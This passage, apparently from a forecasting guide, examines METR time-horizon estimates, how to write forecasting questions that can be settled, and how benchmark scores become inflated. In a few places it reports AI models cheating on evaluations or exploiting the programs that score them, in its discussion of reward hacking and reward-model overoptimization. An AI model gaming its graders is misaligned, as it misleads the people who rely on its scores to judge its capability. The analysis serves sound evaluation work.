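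Faisal got these results second-hand, and the shorter doubling time is easy to overinterpret. Newsroom America says the original plot shows a doubling every four months, which is close to the TH1.1 trend since 2023, but the trend since 2019 was nearer seven months. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, is slightly shorter than four months, but it is inside the TH1.1 interval for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. Forecasters should compare doubling times only if they cover the same years, and preferably the same tasks.

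### How wide the intervals are

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on datasets resampled from the real one. To build each one, a program picks task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then picks tasks and runs in the same way. The program fits the curve again to each dataset, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. The interval therefore shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. It does not include errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve.

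For most models, the interval has run from about half the estimate to about double it. For the strongest models it is wider. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 12 hours, with an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes David Rein of METR, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

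The upper end is so high because the suite has too few tasks that Opus 4.6 can't do. Nineteen of the software engineering tasks should take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee. No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so 66 hours is an extrapolation.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the estimate depends on only six tasks, each 12 hours long, and the slope is fixed at 0.7. A model that passes three of them has a horizon of 12 hours. Passing four would raise the estimate to about 24 hours, and passing two would lower it to about 6. With 60 such tasks, one extra pass would raise the estimate from 12 hours to only about 12 hours 50 minutes. The real suite has more than six long tasks and also uses the shorter ones, so a single result usually matters less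 than in this example, but a handful of tasks can still change the estimate substantially.

METR found a real case of this when it recalculated the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the model's gains over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to TH1.1. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Training on the public tasks could explain such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the noise in an estimate that depends on so few tasks.

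The March 2026 note tests several other changes to the method. The single-slope figure is calculated backwards from METR's adjusted results.

| Change to the method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | About 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
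| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these estimates fall inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours but below METR's published figure. A forecaster who treats 12 hours as the middle of the plausible range is probably starting too high. But if she is predicting what METR will publish, she needs to estimate what METR's own method will produce, even if another method would be more accurate.

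### Errors in the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a very small and biased sample of people. The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 it puts at eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the other 26.

According to the March note, about 80% of individual attempts by people were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. A task listed as eight hours could thus easily take two hours or more than a day. The highest values in noisy data also tend to be too high, and some tasks are at the top of the list only because someone overestimated their length. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

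To estimate the effect, METR added more random noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. This reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. METR also capped all task lengths at eight hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths can't account for most of the horizons' length.

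Witkin's criticism matters less for the long-run trend. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, METR would have to halve every horizon, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR's reply adds that task lengths range over a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would barely affect the slope.

He accepts that recent acceleration is less certain, and credits the point to his colleague Tom Cunningham. Suppose horizons appear to rise from one hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the horizon has risen only to eight hours, which is three doublings, or one every four months. An error confined to long tasks changes the trend because only recent models can do them.

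### The choice of curve

The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but models sometimes do. Each such failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the fitting method makes the whole curve shallower to accommodate it. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, as the table above shows, even though the change improved the model's results. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve was steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

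When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizon for recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with a single slope for all models did best. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does for its published figures, seems to add more noise than information.

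The reply agrees that a more flexible curve would be better in principle. It explains that METR chose the logistic curve because it is easy to understand, because there were too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and because the analysis already requires about 300,000 separate fits. The reply also describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

Nguyen and Fithian dealt with the shortage of tasks by fitting one flexible curve shared by all 26 models, using data from the 228 tasks. The curve shows how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, so the fit needs only one number for each model's ability. They tested their curves by fitting them to about four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. The new estimates did better on average than a logistic curve with a single slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement was for models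 with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the new curve makes less difference to estimates for the leading models of 2026.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian find that this is roughly true for most task lengths, but that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do tasks at one end of this range can usually do those at the other, so a small gain in ability can move the 50% point a long way. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

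Their result is compatible with that of *BRIDGE* (2026), which also studied METR's tasks and found that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation. A straight line can fit well over a range from one second to 30 hours even if the true relationship levels off for part of it. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite.

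The flat stretch matters for trends that start in 2023. GPT-4, released in March of that year, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, released in December 2024, had one of about 40. Models crossed most of the flat stretch in those 21 months, so this tenfold rise may reflect a smaller gain in ability than a tenfold rise elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They did not use release dates to fit their curves, so the trend is not a product of their assumptions.

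They also plotted each model's ability score without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these scores, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own time horizons were. So METR's chart may be a good record of how fast AI ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are wrong about the length of task a model can do.

Forecasters more often need the second kind of information, because they want to know when models will manage tasks that take people a week or a month. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight-line relationship found so far between difficulty and human time must hold for longer tasks. Difficulty could level off again, which would make horizons rise sharply, or it could increase steeply, which would slow their growth. They recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks,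 advice that applies directly to TH2.

### The slope and the gaps between models

METR's long-run trend is more reliable than its estimate for any single model. Unusually easy tasks in a suite raise every model's horizon together, so the slope hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues found that other reasonable ways of weighting the tasks and fitting the line made little difference. METR's reply still defends the long-run slope, which it puts at one doubling every six to seven months, and argues that the slope was always more important than any model's exact horizon. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast based on the 207-day doubling time would be off by only 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years.

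The faster trend since 2024 has weaker support. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025, and said they had low confidence in the trend for those years. TH1.1 gave a steeper slope for the same period, but it relies more on long tasks whose lengths METR has estimated. The evidence favours some acceleration, though its size is much less certain. Both suites show it, and o3 was already well above the long-run line in the 2025 paper.

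A forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from the estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a model would need 3.8 more doublings. That would take about 24 months with a doubling time of 196 days, 16 months with 131 days and 11 months with 89 days. The starting point matters as much. With a doubling time of 131 days, the wait would be 22 months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, but only 6 months if it was 66. Starting from the fitted line is safer than starting from the latest point, because the line combines evidence from many models.

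Small differences between models mean very little. On TH1.1, the interval was 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Comparisons between models are slightly more reliable than these overlapping intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks and some of the errors cancel out. But according to METR's reply, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is just behind the best one, or 10% or 20% ahead of it. Even a large gap can be doubtful near the limit of the suite. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but that nobody can say by how much, so the apparent acceleration could still be a statistical artefact.

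## Writing a question that can be settled

A forecaster who wants to predict METR's next figure has to specify which figure she means, where it will appear and when someone will read it. If she leaves any of this open, two careful people can settle her question in opposite ways from the same chart. Most of the examples here come from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write and settle. Another comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran with one of the forecasting groups described earlier. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, invited the public to predict benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces the survey's METR question and its rules.

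### The source

Some people write a question without at first naming the source that will settle it. One Manifold user asked about a sudden jump in AI's ability to do long tasks, and would accept results from other datasets or even the outcome of a similar question on Metaculus. The user didn't choose METR's 50% horizon as the measure until September 2025, so anyone who bet before then was forecasting something vaguer.

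A question that names METR as its source can still be ambiguous, because METR can publish several numbers for one model. For instance, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* addressed this by specifying METR's "headline" result. In another Manifold question, the author warned that he might cancel all bets if METR published only separate results for different groups of tasks.

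Developers can change their own figures without notice. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a report that OpenAI's draft launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, while the live page gave 99.9%. Both figures match results that the benchmark's makers published for different settings, so OpenAI may have switched to its best run. Two Stanford researchers also complained that OpenAI had changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and back again. A question that relies on a developer's page needs a set date for reading the page and a saved copy of it.

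### Which models count

METR does not measure every model. Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon* let people bet on which of 20 ranges the result would fall in. Under its rules, Sonnet 4.7 would count if METR skipped 4.6, Sonnet 5 would not, and a revised Sonnet 4.5 would cancel the question, but no rule covered what would happen if METR measured none of them. The market was due to close on 31 May 2026, and in August METR's log still had no entry for Sonnet 4.6 or 4.7. METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its reports as a complete record of the most capable models. A question about the best result of any model is less likely to fail in this way than a question about one named model.

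The answer to a question about growth depends on the starting value. Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* was originally going to measure the doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trader objected that this model was already well above the trend, so the question's creator switched to the trend line's value on the model's release date, 40 minutes, which set the target at 80 minutes. Another trader thought this was a mistake, because a single model far above the line could then satisfy the question without any further progress.

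AI Digest's rules also exclude results that give an AI system an unfair advantage over the people METR timed. One example is PASS@k, in which a program grades several answers and keeps the best. Human engineers have no such automatic grader. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one right answer. The rules also let the judge adjust or disqualify scores that contamination has substantially raised.

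### When the tasks change

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI updated the whole FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of its problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. Forecasters had some warning, because Epoch AI had posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It had also adjusted scores in January after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

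Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, or 40%. If Epoch removed none of those 20 and the corrections made no other difference, the model would now score 20 out of 43, or 47%. The answer to a question about passing 45% would change from no to yes without the model solving anything new. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the real update raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. A question about which model leads would therefore have been safer than one about a percentage. Epoch kept the old version online but at first rescored only a selection of notable models, so a question about one particular model might have had no new score to use.

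Counting solved tasks is even riskier, because adding a few easy tasks can raise the count immediately. romeodean (2024) asked for such a count in the Metaculus question *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* Metaculus annulled the question on 1 January 2025, for whatever reason, so its eight forecasters received no score.

Authors of questions about METR's time horizons have handled a possible new suite in very different ways:

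| Question | Rule for a new suite | Position after METR released TH2 on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in 2026 (AI Digest, copied on Manifold) | Use it if it is a clear successor, with tasks of comparable difficulty at each length | The judge must decide whether TH2 is comparable |
| Best horizon by August 2026 (Manifold) | Use the headline result, but cancel if METR no longer gives one and the new tests are hard to compare | Unaffected, because the question closed on 31 October |
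| Best horizon in 2026 (Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*) | None | The author must invent a rule |
| Doubling in under seven months (Manifold) | Accept METR or a successor organisation using a "demonstrably equivalent methodology" | Unaffected, because the question closed in October 2025 |

AI Digest's rule is the most useful of these, but it is hard to apply to TH2. TH2 includes more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that models are weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. If a 20-hour task in TH2 is harder for AI than a 20-hour task in TH1.1, the suites are not really comparable. But METR regards measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 as unreliable, so keeping the old suite would not solve the problem either.

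Several bets could depend on the rule missing from the question about the best horizon in 2026, whose thresholds include 36, 40 and 45 hours. Faisal relays a report that Astra can do tasks of about a working week on the new suite. If that means 40 hours, a TH2 figure would pass the 36-hour threshold and miss the 45-hour one, and the result at 40 hours would depend on the exact number. The question's author could also reject TH2 entirely, since the rules refer only to METR's original paper.

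It helps to know who makes such decisions. If a question's rules leave a lot of discretion, its judge should have no forecast at stake. The person who wrote the question about a sudden jump promised not to bet on it. AI Digest gives the final say to Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which has also registered its own forecasts through the survey.

### The harness

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best result was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. A question that asked only whether any model would score 90% by the end of the year could therefore resolve either way.

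The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

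ARC Prize replied at the time that its official scores left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. After testing Astra, it decided to publish results with and without those settings, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the harnesses. A question written in July about the highest official score would have had two possible answers in September.

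Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the gain on the same harness was 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large.

The Standard harness is better for comparing developers. But a forecaster interested in when AI will automate research may prefer the Provider Adapter, since a company automating its own research would presumably let its models use their memory. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so someone writing a question about METR's headline figure can accept METR's choice.

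### The spending limit

A limit on spending can also change which results count. The table gives Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 at different levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
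| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With a cost limit of $25,000, every result on the Provider Adapter would count and none on the Standard harness would. A question writer who added the limit to exclude extravagant runs would unintentionally restrict the question to one harness.

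AI Digest limits an AI system's spending to what it would cost to pay people to reach the same level. To calculate this limit, the judge ranks the tasks by how much people would charge to complete them. If the system solves 60% of the tasks, the judge adds up the cost of the cheapest 60%, then adds the cost of the most expensive task in that group once for each task the system failed. Suppose ten tasks cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and a system solves six. The cheapest six cost $2,100 in total, and four failures at $600 each add $2,400, so the system may spend up to $4,500.

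This rule excludes wasteful brute force without setting an arbitrary spending limit. But the judge can apply it only if the benchmark's publisher releases a price for every task and the cost of every run.

### Success rates and growth rates

When METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, the model had the longest time horizon so far at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, however, its horizon was only 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The answer to "Will Opus 4.5 set a new time-horizon record?" would therefore have been yes at 50% and no at 80%.

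Questions about doubling times also need a formula for calculating them. In Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, a trader calculated that the growth from o3 to GPT-5 implied a doubling time of 6.5 months, and assumed that the question had already resolved yes. Another replied that o3 was slightly above the trend, which made later growth look slow. They disagreed about whether to compare two models or fit a line to more of them.

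AI Digest fits a line, which according to an explanation in the comments on Manifold covers each model that set a record on its release during the previous 12 months. Suppose the record is 5 hours at the start of the year, 5.1 hours after eight months and 20 hours after 12 months. Comparing the first and last values gives two doublings in 12 months, or one every 6 months. A line fitted to the logarithms of all three values gives a doubling time of about 7 months. The survey's answer ranges are only half a month wide, so the two methods would put the answer in different ranges.

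### Revised figures

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker on 20 February 2026. Aigazine, a technology site, reported the first estimate as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected its curve fitting, which reduced the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

Suppose the question had been whether METR would report a horizon above 12 hours by the end of March. Someone reading the tracker on 1 March would have settled it as yes, but someone reading it on 10 March would have seen a figure one minute too short and settled it as no. A third person could still have argued for yes on 10 March, because METR had reported 14.5 hours.

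The rules of two real questions leave them open to this problem. The question about the best horizon in 2026 has thresholds that include 12 and 14 hours, and its author allows each threshold to resolve as soon as a model passes it. Under that rule, someone could have settled both as yes in late February, days before METR withdrew the figure. The question about the best horizon by August has ranges of 8 to 12 hours and 12 to 16 hours, with exactly 12 hours in the higher range. The correction moved Opus 4.6 from the higher range to the lower one, at 11 hours 59 minutes, and rounding that to 12 hours would move it back.

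An author could settle the question using the first published figure, the highest figure ever published or the figure on a fixed date. The first figure gives the quickest answer, but it preserves mistakes. The highest figure also preserves mistakes, and it favours the largest overestimate. Reading the tracker on a fixed date some weeks after the deadline gives METR time to find errors, and the corrected figure is more useful for revising a long-run forecast.

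Wider gaps between thresholds would also help, since small differences between time horizons mean little. The question about the best horizon in 2026 has thresholds at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 hours, which are only about 5% apart. The ranges should be logarithmic, as a trader on the question about Sonnet 4.6 suggested, so that each covers the same proportional increase.

A question needs a rule for results reported as lower bounds. If METR said only that a model's horizon was at least 16 hours, a question with a 14-hour threshold would resolve yes, but nobody could settle one with a 24-hour threshold. Treating "at least 16" as 16 would resolve the 24-hour question as no, even though METR didn't have long enough tasks to tell whether the model reached 24 hours.

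### Late results and missing ones

A question's deadline can apply to a model's release, METR's test or the publication of the result. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and often takes much longer to publish the result. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it to its results on 4 February 2026. A question about results published by the end of 2025 would have missed it. A question about models released by then would also have missed it with a 30-day allowance for METR to report, like the one in the question about doubling in under seven months. The two-month allowance in the question about August would have been long enough. AI Digest lets its judge include late results if the later testing gave the model no unfair advantage, such as a better harness.

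METR may also publish no usable result. In late 2025, someone polled its staff about the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported a similar measure. According to results a trader copied into the comments on Manifold, twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% for 32 hours. About half of those polled were technical researchers. Respondents put the chance that the question would resolve unambiguously at only about 60%. METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, and its staff did not know whether they could produce enough in time.

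Taken at face value, these averages give a 41% chance of a clear yes at 16 hours (0.6 × 0.68), a 19% chance of a clear no and a 40% chance of no clear answer. A forecaster needs to know how the question treats an ambiguous result, because she should say 68% if it cancels the question but 41% if it counts as no.

Cancelling a question is fairer to forecasters, but it can bias the record. METR is most likely to run out of long tasks when models are improving quickly, so if those questions are cancelled, more of the remaining ones will come from periods of slow progress. A separate question about whether METR will publish a usable figure keeps some of the information that cancelling would lose.

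### A weak question rewritten

Consider the question "Will AI reach a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027?" It doesn't specify who measures the horizon, at what success rate or on which tasks. Even "one month" could mean about 167 working hours or more than 700 hours on the calendar. A better version would be: "Which of these lengths will the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tracker exceed, for models released by 31 December 2027: 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640 hours?" It would have the following rules:

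1. The judge, who may not forecast the question, uses the main 50% estimates on METR's tracker, without rounding. Figures from developers and news reports do not count.
2. A model counts if the public or ordinary business customers could use it by 31 December 2027.
3. Estimates must come from TH2. If METR has moved to a newer suite, the judge takes the three strongest models measured on both suites and divides each new estimate by the old one. The new suite counts if the middle ratio is between 0.67 and 1.5. Otherwise the judge cancels the question.
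4. METR's choices about the harness, spending and cheating apply. If METR gives several estimates for a model and none is clearly the main one, the lowest counts.
5. The judge reads the tracker on 31 March 2028 and saves a copy. Nothing resolves earlier, and later corrections do not matter.
6. If METR gives only a lower bound, lengths below it resolve yes. The judge cancels any higher length that no other model's estimate exceeds.
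7. If METR has published no estimate for any model released in the second half of 2027, the judge cancels the whole question. A companion question asks how likely a full or partial cancellation is.

The limits in the third rule are a judgement call. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, which is within the limits, but its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which is just outside them. Under this rule, the result for a third model could have decided whether the new suite counted. The question's author could choose wider limits, but should do so before seeing the new results.

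The lengths double at each step because METR's estimates are too noisy to support finer distinctions. METR corrected its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, which would not have changed any of the answers to a similar question with lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours.

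## How optimisation raises a score more than the capability

To learn from a settled question, a forecaster needs to know how much of the gain in a score is inflation. Developers sometimes inflate scores deliberately, but most of the causes can arise without anyone trying to cheat.

### Routes of inflation

Contamination is the most direct way to raise a score more than the capability, because it lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Esposito and Zhang note that a developer may train on test questions deliberately or collect them by accident with other text from the web. They argue that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions. If so, contamination raises the scores of the strongest models less, because they could have answered the easy questions anyway.

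Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and then advertised its o3 model with a score on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3 came out, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. OpenAI's access to the problems does not prove that o3's score was contaminated or too high, but outsiders had to take the company's word that it had not trained on the test.

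A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. Branford and Kraft cite the suspicion that some developers choose training examples so similar to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, that the effect is close to memorisation. Similar examples do not prove that a developer was targeting the test, because a company that only wanted to sell a good coding assistant would collect many of the same ones.

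Reinforcement learning can inflate scores even if the developer has never looked at the benchmark. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards its successes, which makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. This training is easiest to do on tasks that a computer can mark, and benchmark designers prefer those tasks for the same reason. In its reply to critics, METR points out that anything a computer can grade can become a training environment. To make a gradable test that didn't overstate performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the AI companies do, which is hard.

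Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Scores on tasks that are easy to grade will therefore tend to rise faster than overall research ability.

Developers can raise a score without changing the model by tuning the harness. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. The higher score is a fairer description of what customers are buying if they can use the same settings, but the gain may disappear on other tasks if engineers wrote tools or prompts for a single benchmark. Harness tuning is nearly always deliberate but not necessarily deceptive. It is most likely to mislead when engineers try many versions on the test itself and keep the best, since some of the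 best version's advantage will be luck. METR avoids this by choosing its harness on separate practice tasks.

The least direct way to raise a score is to choose which results to publish. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". According to Branford and Kraft, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers who assumed that one model had earned all the scores would have overestimated that model.

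Choosing the best result can also inflate a score, even when every test is run honestly. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the versions' true level. Private testing on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, lets developers select results in this way.

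Forecasters can introduce a similar selection effect by asking about a record. A question about the longest time horizon on METR's tracker resolves on the highest of several noisy estimates, and that estimate will usually be too high even if METR doesn't favour any model. METR also skips some releases because its capacity is limited. This has little effect on the record unless METR skips a strong model, which would make the record too low.

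### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of mechanism by which optimisation separates a measure, or proxy, from a goal. For a forecaster, the proxy is a benchmark score and the goal is the ability it should reflect. The paper expands on Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and in both, the four mechanisms can occur together.

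Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on an imperfect measure. The model at the top of a leaderboard is probably good but has probably also been lucky, so its ability is likely to be a little worse than its score suggests. This is unavoidable while the measure contains any error. Garrabrant regards it as by far the most benign kind of Goodhart effect, because the highest scorer is still the best choice on average.

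In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Height generally helps in basketball, but Wadlow needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. First, people may have learned a simplified relationship that fits well only over the range they have observed. For example, METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, but this fails on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Second, the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge, which may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. METR has a similar problem when a model's horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the suite.

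Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by a method that does not raise the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' marks, which makes the marks less useful and teaches the pupils nothing. Contamination makes benchmark scores less useful in much the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant also imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique. The pupils' marks on two related tests may both improve, but each mark becomes a worse predictor of the other. A developer who trains a model to recognise a benchmark's answer format and usual tricks may get a similar result.

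*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how training could raise a score more than the capability it is meant to measure. Developers often train a model using a second model that has learned to predict which answers are good. Longer answers may tend to be better only because they are more informative. If the second model has learned to reward length, further training will produce longer answers that are no more informative.

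Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes to change the score. As Garrabrant notes, it does not occur when people only choose among cases that already have high scores. A customer who buys the top-scoring model is still subject to regressional Goodhart, but her choice does not change what the model can do. However, the developer may have distorted the score before she sees it.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party has its own reasons to raise the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. Some customers choose AI models by benchmark score, so a developer that wants sales has a reason to prepare a special version of its model for the test, as LeCun's account of Llama 4 suggests. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's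 original law.

The model can also be the adversary, by exploiting the program that scores it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak, but warns that its findings might not hold for stronger ones. By 2026, METR had to decide how to count runs in which models cheated.

The regressional kind is the easiest to correct, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule to do so. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the score and the capability can change abruptly as optimisation gets stronger.

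### How much of a lead is real

Suppose that a model's score S is the sum of its ability A, measured in score points, and a random error E:

S = A + E

The error averages zero and is independent of ability, so strong models are no more likely than weak ones to be lucky. A forecaster sees that one model's score is well above the average and wants to estimate how much of the lead is real. The best straight-line estimate multiplies the lead by this fraction:

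r = cov(A, S) / var(S)

The variance, var, measures how widely a quantity is spread (it is the average squared distance from the mean), and the covariance, cov, measures how closely two quantities move together. Because the error is independent of ability, cov(A, S) is just var(A), and var(S) is var(A) + var(E). The real share of the lead is therefore:

r = var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(error))

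If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points and the errors have one of 4 points, the variances are 64 and 16, so ability accounts for 64 / 80, or 80%, of the variance in scores. When the average score is 60% and one model gets 70%, the forecaster should expect 8 points of its 10-point lead to be real and 2 to be luck. The model should therefore score about 68% on a new set of equally difficult tasks. The forecaster should also expect 80% of the gap between any two models in the group to be real.

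A smaller share of a lead is likely to be real when models are closer together in ability. Suppose the forecaster compares only the leading models, whose abilities have a standard deviation of 4 points. The variances are now equal, so only half of any lead is likely to be real. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones well can therefore be a poor guide to which company is ahead.

Saturation makes this worse. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a score consists of quality, a systematic bias and a noise term, with only the noise divided by the benchmark's validity, B. Halving B doubles the standard deviation of the noise and quadruples its variance. In the example with a ratio of 4 to 1, the error variance would rise from 16 to 64, and the real share would fall from 80% to 50%.

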